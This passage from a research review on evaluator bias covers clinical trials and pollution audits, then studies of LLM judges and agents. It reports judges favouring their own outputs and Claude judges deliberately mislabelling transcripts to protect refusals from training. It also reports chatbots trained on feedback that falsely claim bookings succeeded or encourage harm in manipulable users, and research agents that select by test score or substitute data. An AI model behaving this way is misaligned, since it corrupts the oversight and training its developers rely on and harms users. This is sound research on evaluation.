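The choice of meta-analyses may also have hidden an effect. In a field where bias is an obvious danger, every trial may use blinding, which would have left MetaBLIND with nothing to compare. People who write reviews may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when the two kinds give similar results. Some trials in the blinded group may not have stayed blinded, for instance because a drug's side effects revealed who was taking it.

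An average exaggeration of about 10% would fit both findings. MetaBLIND's interval for assessors runs from 0.86 to 1.18, and the interval from the 21 trials with two assessors runs from 0.43 to 0.96. The bias need not be the same size in both sets, though, because they tested different kinds of treatment. Only five of the 21 trials tested drugs, and most of the others tested surgery or other procedures, whereas about half of the 397 trials in MetaBLIND's comparison were drug trials. The newer set of 43 trials also shows a larger bias outside drug trials.

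The trials with two assessors are better evidence than MetaBLIND on whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's judgement, because they compare judgements of the same patients. They may understate the bias if assessors take more care when they know that a colleague is judging the same patients. MetaBLIND more directly addresses how much published results would change if every trial used blinding, but its estimate is imprecise. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, and comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence of the same thing. In MetaBLIND, Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding where they can.

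Blinding is also unlikely to remove the gap between sponsored and independent trials, because satisfactory blinding was already more common among the sponsored trials in the Cochrane review.

### Committees that review events, and central readers of scans

A trial can also send the evidence to experts outside the hospital for assessment, which researchers call central adjudication. In stroke trials, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a doctor at the site usually assesses the outcome first and then sends brain scans, records or video to a central team of experts. The trial usually uses the experts' verdict in its analysis.

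Changing who assesses outcomes seems to alter a trial's estimated treatment effect very little on average. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, compared treatment effects based on site assessors' verdicts with those based on committees' verdicts, for events that require judgement, and found no difference on average. The review covered 47 trials, according to *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone*. That paper reports a similar result from the follow-up of a trial of steroids given before birth, where questionnaires combined with administrative records gave about the same treatment effects as outcomes that experts had reviewed.

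In the POINT stroke trial, 4,881 patients took aspirin with either clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, or a placebo. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that independent review did not substantially change the estimates. The site investigators had been trained and did not know who was taking clopidogrel.

The reason is that a blinded doctor's mistakes don't favour either treatment. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, with 50 strokes on the drug and 100 on placebo. If site doctors wrongly diagnose a stroke in 2% of the patients who didn't have one, they will report 69 strokes on the drug and 118 on placebo. The drug will appear to cut the risk by 42% instead of the true 50%. A committee that removes the false diagnoses will correct only this modest error, which made the drug look less effective. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in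 clinical trials* concludes that when both kinds of assessor are blinded, central assessment helps only if the central assessors make fewer mistakes. Researchers often don't know whether central assessors are more accurate than site doctors.

Unblinded site doctors can make errors that favour one treatment, so a committee has more to correct. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues found that the comparison between site assessors and committees depended on whether the site assessors were blinded, and they suggest that committees may matter most when those assessors are unblinded. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than the overall average.

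The comparison also depended on how cases reached the committee. Many committees review only the events that sites report, so they can reject a false heart attack but cannot find a missed one. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 100 patients in each group have a heart attack. If unblinded doctors fail to report 20 of the heart attacks in the drug group and five in the placebo group, the committee will receive 80 cases from the drug group and 95 from the placebo group. Even if it judged every case correctly, the drug would appear to prevent 16% of heart attacks. The committee would need to see a random sample of patients with no reported events to find the missing cases.

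Cancer trials are useful for studying bias in site assessments because in many of them everyone knows which treatment each patient receives. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared site investigators' assessments with those of central reviewers. The investigators slightly overestimated the effect on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer getting worse, but there was no sign that they overestimated the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

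The difference may be small because investigators measure tumours on a scan against fixed thresholds, which leaves less room for hope to affect the result than an overall impression of a patient does. It may also be small because central readers depend on the sites for their scans. If a local doctor decides too early that a patient's cancer has grown and stops the treatment, the central reader may have no later scan to show when it really grew. In addition, only about half of the reports that claimed to have both kinds of assessment gave both results, and trials where the two disagreed may have been less likely to publish both.

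### Raters who also decide who enters a trial

In psychiatric trials, the person who scores the patients often has an interest in the score before treatment begins. A depression trial usually admits only patients above a certain severity, and sites are under pressure to recruit. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* describes how investigators, deliberately or not, inflate the scores of borderline patients enough for them to qualify. Later scores are more accurate, so the patients seem to have improved.

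Suppose a trial requires a score of at least 20, and a rater gives 20 to a patient who should score 17. If the patient's condition stays the same, an honest rater will give 17 a month later, and the patient will appear to have improved by three points. This happens in both groups, so it does not favour the drug. It may even hide a real benefit, because people who are only mildly ill have less to gain from treatment. The inflated score gives the site another participant but makes the sponsor's trial more likely to fail, so an evaluator's own interests can bias a measurement against the company paying for it.

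One remedy is to have central raters, who have no part in recruitment, interview patients by video or telephone. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that eight to ten central raters could replace the 60 to 75 raters in a trial with 30 sites, and a smaller group is also easier to train to score consistently.

*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) compared which patients with major depression site raters and central raters would have admitted, and how much improvement each group recorded in patients on placebo. The central raters recorded less improvement, which Kobak and colleagues attributed to more reliable ratings. Kobak worked for MedAvante, so this evidence about independent evaluators comes partly from a company that sells central rating services.

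A conference poster by MedAvante (2010) reports on another trial, which used an anxiety scale. Central raters would have excluded 63 of the 122 patients the sites had admitted. The sites recorded an average improvement on placebo of 9.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the central raters, as one would expect if the sites had inflated the entry scores. But neither set of ratings showed a significant difference between the drug and placebo, so the central ratings, even if they were more accurate, did not change the conclusion.

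A smaller recorded improvement isn't necessarily more accurate, since an interviewer on a screen may notice less. In another depression trial with both site and central raters, the patients' own questionnaires showed more improvement than either group of raters recorded. The site raters' scores showed a significant benefit of the treatment over placebo at the end of the blinded phase, while the central raters' scores did not. The scores alone can't show whether the site raters detected a real effect that the central raters missed or had worked out who was getting the treatment.

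How raters conduct the interview may matter more than where they are. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* describes a re-examination of taped interviews from a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine. The drug's advantage over placebo was much larger when interviewers kept to a set format, asked the same questions and took enough time. However, the analysis was retrospective and covered only some of the tapes from a single trial, and three later reports questioned whether changing the interviews increases the difference between drug and placebo.

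A cheaper remedy leaves the raters in place. The trial can use one scale to decide who enters and another to measure the outcome. The site still has an incentive to inflate entry scores to recruit patients, but doing so no longer creates a false improvement in the result. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* reports that some psychiatric trials have used separate scales successfully.

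### Pollution auditors whom the factories did not choose

In all of these medical studies, researchers changed what the assessors knew or where they worked. None tested what happens when the evaluated party loses the power to appoint its evaluator. Ahn and colleagues' study of investigators with financial ties could not separate the effect of a payment from the effect of a company's choice of whom to pay. Researchers can avoid that problem by running an experiment that randomly assigns who keeps the power to choose.

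*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution. The control group kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

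For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool. They also had the auditors' readings rechecked.

Duflo and colleagues found that the usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. This resembles the excess of barely significant results that Decker and Ottaviani found in trials registered late, where the people reporting the numbers also knew what figure they needed.

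Under the new system, auditors wrongly described a much smaller share of plants as meeting the limits. A Harvard Business School summary for managers, published under the same title, puts the difference in misleadingly favourable audits at 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution, which is more important than the change in the reports because it suggests that the old audits had been protecting the polluters. A plant that can get a clean report whatever it emits has little reason to spend money on filters. Similarly, an AI developer that can always find a lenient evaluator has less reason to fix its model.

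The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which part was responsible. Under random assignment, an auditor can't win business by being lenient, but a plant that still paid its auditor directly could delay or withhold the money after a bad report. Payment from a common pool removes that threat, but it would do little by itself if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors would compete to be the most agreeable. Rechecking might have made auditors more honest even under the old system, if getting caught had consequences. Separating these effects would require groups of plants that received only one or two of the changes.

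The same package would also probably have a smaller effect on drug trials. Auditors in Gujarat were routinely reporting false numbers, so there was much to correct, while most of the bias in medical assessment seems to come from honest people judging ambiguous cases. Pollution is also a physical quantity, so someone else could check an auditor's reading by measuring again at the same chimney. A second psychiatrist who disagrees with a depression score, or a second grader who disagrees about an essay, doesn't prove that the first one was wrong.

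## Experiments on models that write tests and grade answers

With language models, researchers can easily change the evaluator and nothing else. They can send the same answer to eight judges, or tell one judge two different things about who wrote it, and compare the scores. They can also have several models each write a version of a test and see which model scores highest on each version.

### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

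Developers have begun using models to write benchmarks because new models soon reach near-perfect scores on the old ones, and people are slow to write replacements. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such benchmarks favour the models that wrote them, using three leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, and all three models translated every text into English. The study used Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish rather than widely used languages, which all three models translate almost perfectly.

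The researchers separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. To isolate writing, they had models write the texts and an independent program score the translations. To isolate grading, they had models grade translations of texts that people had written. In a third set-up, the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations.

Self-bias here is how many places higher a model ranks on its own test than on the other models' tests. For example, Claude had an average rank of 1.12 on the test it wrote and graded, where 1 is best. It averaged 1.56 on Gemini's test and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, or 1.67 across the two, so its self-bias was 0.55 places. Each model ranked first on its own test.

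| Places gained on the model's own test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model wrote and graded the test | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Adding the grading role increased the bias significantly for all three models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But the biases may not simply add up. In a separate breakdown, grading alone moved GPT-4.1 up 0.44 places, more than both roles together did in the table. This comparison is rough because the two sets of averages seem to cover different languages.

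The measure also treats the other two models' rankings as correct, so the figures in the table probably overstate each model's own bias. Suppose three models translate equally well and rankings have no ties. A fair judge would give itself an average rank of 2. If the other two judges always put themselves first, they would give the fair judge an average rank of 2.5, and it would seem to favor itself by half a place.

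Some of the bias from test writing arises because models avoid difficult material. When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts were easier to translate. But the bias remained when they wrote only the texts. In languages they know poorly, models tend to repeat themselves, each in its own way. About 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

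More varied texts reduced the advantage somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 that least resembled the rest and compared them with 50 random ones, using the independent program to score the translations. The advantage fell from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1. Claude's advantage of 0.05 places became a disadvantage of the same size. When the models also graded the translations, choosing varied texts did not significantly reduce GPT-4.1's bias.

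Writing the test in English made more difference. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, none gained more than about 0.15 places on its own test. Results were similar for open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1 still gained 0.2 places in English. This kind of bias may therefore be small in many English tests. It is largest in languages with few human-written tests, where developers have the most reason to let a model write one.

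The translation tests had no answer key. When a model also writes the key, its mistakes in the key cause most of the bias. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models. They define self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus its ratio on a test written by people. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, has a ratio of 1.10. If it matches their average on the human-written test, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10. The measured self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

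Yuan and colleagues then replaced the questions, the wording and the answer key separately to measure how much each contributed. The model's own answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics accounted for most of the rest, and writing style contributed the least. To see why the key matters so much, suppose a model gets 10 of 100 problems wrong and makes the same 10 mistakes in the key. It will score 100 on its own test, while a rival that solves every problem will score 90.

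Their remedy is to have several models write the test together. The models pool their ideas for topics, reword each other's questions and look at each other's answers before settling the answer key. The final test takes more questions from models whose tests give results close to the pooled ones. This brought self-bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with high-quality human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. However, the method relies on the models making different mistakes. If they all misread a question in the same way, the answer key will still be wrong, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

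### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be ranking them correctly. To find out whether it is biased, researchers need to know how good the answers are, or at least how other judges rate them.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different models judged the same answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank its own author gave it. Writing good answers does not raise this figure, because the other models rank good answers highly too.

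On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight ranked their own answers higher, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions. Part of the 1.22 comes from the other judges' self-preference, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move other answers down. This part is only about an eighth with eight judges, but would be a third with three.

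A simpler measure is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's, but it can be misleading.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Own answer ranked above a rival's | Positions gained from its own judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |

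Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below its rivals', so it looks unbiased on the simple measure, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges already ranked it second on average, so it could gain only about one position. Its score of 0.97 is close to that maximum and is not evidence that it is less biased than the GPT models.

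A model's preference for its own answers can also show up in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of five, than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two positions higher. It seems to have graded strictly overall, but its own answers less strictly than others.

Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias, 1.26 positions, when they removed the scoring criteria. The bias was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Doctors had not finished their blind review of the answers, so it's unclear whose rankings were more accurate. A model judging its own answers applies the same standard of good medical advice that it used to write them, and that standard may sometimes be better than the other judges'.

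In *Composition, Not Conversation*, a study mainly of how models answer questions about pictures, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) also had eleven open models grade their own and one another's conversations. They used statistics to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. Suppose a model's answers pass 50% of the time across all judges, a judge passes 60% of answers across all models, and the overall pass rate is 48%. One would expect that judge to pass 50 + 60 − 48 = 62% of that model's answers. If the model is judging itself and passes 66%, the extra 4 percentage points are self-preference.

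All eleven models favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points, and the other ten by about 1.6 on average. For most models, the choice of judge mattered far more than self-preference, since the strictest judge passed 40% of answers and the most lenient passed 72%. In a sample of 400 conversations, a majority vote of all eleven models matched human judgments 96% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

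Researchers don't need to rely on other judges when a program can check the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements such as avoiding commas or writing code that passes a certain test. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed requirements that an output had failed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A fair judge has a ratio of 1, however strict or lenient it is.

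On code, most of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so its ratio describes rare mistakes. It might also have made those mistakes because a strong model's failures tend to be subtle and hard for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs within four groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

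Precise criteria are therefore not enough to prevent self-preference, and with vaguer criteria the effect could be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with many subjective criteria, self-preference added nearly 11 points out of 100 to the smallest Gemma model's score and more than 4 to GPT-5's. But the two Llama models wrongly passed their own outputs less often than other models' outputs. These estimates are less certain because they treat the majority vote of five judges as the correct answer.

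### Judges from the same family

To avoid having a model grade itself, developers often use a different model from the same company as the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favoured other models in their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, likewise found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were overall.

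In the medical study, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate how much judges favoured the family's other answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never letting a judge score its own output. It also cites research from 2025 in which judges favoured models that behave like them. If that holds generally, a judge from another company may not be independent either, particularly if it was trained on similar data.

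Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Such a panel also can't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example. Model judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Researchers who checked one judge only against other judges would have missed both problems.

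### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Hiding which model wrote an answer is the closest equivalent to blinding in a drug trial, but it barely affected the medical results. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges were presumably responding to the style or content of the answers.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections.

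That preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The remaining difference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With them included, the difference was 0.18. However, an analysis that included all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them also found no significant effect. The selections did carry traces of the models that made them, since a simple program identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges may not have detected these traces, or the traces may not have affected their scores.

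In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when the label named the judge as the author, and the true author made no difference. All ten judges showed the effect. Six raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

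The effect was smaller for full-length research proposals, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. However, judges rated a proposal as slightly less feasible when the label named them as its author.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where naming the authors slightly reduced self-preference. But the medical labels gave model names, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which a model may not identify as its own, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical answers also had a recognisable style, so the names may have added little information. Hiding authorship from judges seems safest, but it will not remove any preference that comes from the text.

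Some leading models barely change their ratings when told who produced the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which models rated how safely an AI agent had behaved. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, although a small Claude model had produced all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

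Unsafe behaviour may leave less room for opinion than a plan for a story, which could partly explain why the effect was so small. The test also measures only the reaction to a stated author, so it can't rule out a preference for Claude's way of writing or reasoning. This matters because Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 grade how well Mythos Preview followed the company's written principles for its models. The company acknowledged that a grader may give a model favourable scores because the two reason alike.

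### Judges that consider what the label is for

A judge may also give a verdict that contradicts its own reading of the evidence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Anthropic researchers, called this motivated mislabelling in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They first suspected it when Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled some safety-test transcripts in which Claude models had stopped or delayed experiments they had clear instructions to run.

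For a controlled test, the team chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction from its operator, the person or company using it. The operator wants help with experiments designed to distress AI systems in ten transcripts, and with a system for surveilling citizens in the other eight. The judge had to label the model "compliant" or "non-compliant" with its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers had assigned it by hand, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed.

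The three conditions differed only in the stated use of the label. In the standard condition, the prompt told the judge that its developer would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so a correct label would help to train models not to refuse. In the reversed condition, the developer would discourage the behaviour in "compliant" transcripts, so a correct label would protect refusals. The third condition did not mention how the developer would use the labels. Each judge made 90 calls per condition, five per transcript.

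Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard condition, 16.7% in the reversed condition and 27.8% with no stated use. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%, 3.3% and 18.9% of calls, respectively. The table also shows results for the other Claude judges and the effect of a stricter rubric.

| Judge | Wrong label, standard condition | Wrong label, no stated use | No valid label, standard condition with stricter rubric |
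|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 37.8% |

Ordinary self-preference cannot explain the change, because the transcripts and their author were the same in every condition. The judges' written reasoning also suggests that the stated use caused the change. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 described the labelling task as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". The difference between the conditions is stronger evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts.

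A judge biased toward protecting refusals and an unbiased judge would both give the correct label in the reversed condition, so the low error rates there do not show that the judges had become more careful. Developers who tested a judge only in cases where its values favor the correct label would not discover the bias.

Some of the errors had a different cause. When the prompt did not mention how the developer would use the labels, judges that answered incorrectly often reasoned that a refusal complied with some higher rule, such as a safety norm. That prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, so the judge might have guessed how the labels would be used. But removing this description made a significant difference to only one of the four Claude judges the team tested.

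The effect also appeared in a longer task. Lynch and colleagues used an AI agent, called an auditor, to test other models in simulated situations. They asked the auditor to label the tested model's behaviour at the end of each session, and ran ten sessions for each auditor in each condition. In the standard condition, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. In the reversed condition, none of the 30 labels was wrong.

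### Stricter rubrics and the option to abstain

Under the team's stricter rubric, any refusal, delay or question counted as non-compliance, even if the model's reasons were ethical. In the standard condition, this rubric reduced the share of calls that Mythos Preview labeled wrongly from 85.6% to 6.7%. For the other Claude judges, the share fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%.

For most of the models, however, much of the improvement came from returning no valid label, usually because they deliberately refused. Mythos Preview returned only 22 valid labels in 90 calls, and six of those were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 responded much better to the stricter rubric and gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. A refusal is less harmful than a false label because the developer can see it, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to object openly.

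The researchers also added a "decline to label" option to the original rubric. In the standard condition, the Claude judges now abstained on most calls, but they still gave wrong labels on 4.4% of calls for Mythos Preview, 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. None of them ever gave the correct label, so a developer who discarded the abstentions would have kept only wrong labels from these judges. Abstaining is therefore useful only if a person or another judge then labels those cases.

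Using another company's model as the judge would have avoided most of the errors in this experiment. In the standard condition with the original rubric, the rate of wrong labels was 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank companies' judges. They chose subjects that Claude models often treat as moral issues, and every refusal came from a Claude model. They did not search as hard for subjects on which GPT or Gemini models might change a label, so those models could have similar weaknesses on other subjects.

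Developers could also avoid telling the judge what its labels are for. This is easy to do, and the errors were much less common when the prompt did not mention a use for the labels. It is harder to hide the purpose from an agent that can explore its environment. In another of the team's simulations, Claude Opus 4.7 had to label transcripts as part of a coding job. It read the documentation, worked out that "non-compliant" labels would train models not to refuse, and submitted "compliant" labels instead.

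## Experiments on models that can affect which raters, benchmarks or checks are used

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which a model could affect which evaluators, tests or results counted towards its score. None of those below lets a model choose its raters from a pool. The closest involve chatbots that learn which users are easy to please, research agents that pick their own benchmarks and results, and agents that write their own checks.

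### Learning which users are easy to please

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that this can teach a model to single out manipulable users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' ratings and used the updated model in the next round.

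In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

All the users in that setting rewarded the false claim. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users manipulable, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. The conversation included background that suggested the user was either gullible and dependent or independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the background didn't describe the manipulable users as gullible.

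Training can teach a chatbot to treat some users differently even when they make up only 2% of the total. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that encourages everybody gets two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of gets all 100. The gain is small, but the chatbot loses no good ratings from the other 98 users, so training keeps reinforcing this behavior.

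An average score barely reflects this behaviour because it occurs in so few conversations. In a test on a representative sample of users, about 2% of replies would be harmful, and there might be none if the prompts lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like the ones used in training, but usually only the developer has those.

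They tested two remedies. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

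The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people could be manipulated this way. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one model. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues reported from a study with real people that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. This supports the idea that models learn to influence raters, but not that they learn to single out particular raters.

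Paid raters should be harder to target than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will read its answer, so only tactics that work on raters in general will raise its ratings. Williams and colleagues make an exception for raters who chat with the model, because those raters reveal something about themselves.

The chatbot in these experiments adapted to whichever users it got. If it could also decide when to ask for a rating, it could ask mainly the users who were easy to please. This is an inference, but the reward would favour this behaviour for the same reason it favoured adapting to users.

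### Research agents that choose their own benchmarks

AI systems that carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper, often choose the tests for their own methods, as a drug company chooses a comparator. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four failures in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which the system had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

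One experiment tested whether AI systems would choose easy benchmarks. It used 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, given random names and listed in random order. The systems had to choose four. They could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels to test whether the systems trained on the test data. A system without access to the test answers could then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

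For the third test, they defined two equally valid accuracy measures. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then reversed labels in a way that lowered one measure more than the other, to see whether the systems would report only the higher score.

The last test examined which experiment a system would take forward. The researchers gave it five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

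| Possible failure | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | No preference for easy ones, but 82% of runs took the first four on the list | 47% of choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when previous scores were hidden |
| Training on test data | Not found, but 2 of 20 runs used a subset of the data or made-up data | Not found, but 5 of 20 runs did the same |
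| Reporting only the better measure | Not found, but the choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions | Not found, but 40% of runs reported neither measure |
| Choosing by test score | Picked the best candidate on the other data in 78.5% of trials, and in 43.5% after the reversal | Picked it in 82% of trials, and in 31.5% after the reversal |

Some of these choices were careless rather than self-serving. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory always reported that measure alone, even in the ten runs where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 may have treated a high previous score as a sign of a good benchmark. Its choice of benchmarks would still have made any new method look better than a fair sample of the datasets would.

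The substituted data had a larger effect on the results. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of the five affected runs, although the limit should have been about 70% or 80%. The systems' papers did not always disclose the substitution.

The clearest bias was in choosing by test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, compared with none before. The cause is that, in both systems, the component that compares experiments can see the test results. A developer could fix this by hiding those results until the system has chosen. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but a newer model with the same access could also choose by test score.

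Luo and colleagues also asked a separate model to check a set of projects for the four failures, which were present in half of them. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. As with clinical trials, the paper alone wasn't enough to reveal what its author had left out.

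### Selective reporting by newer agents

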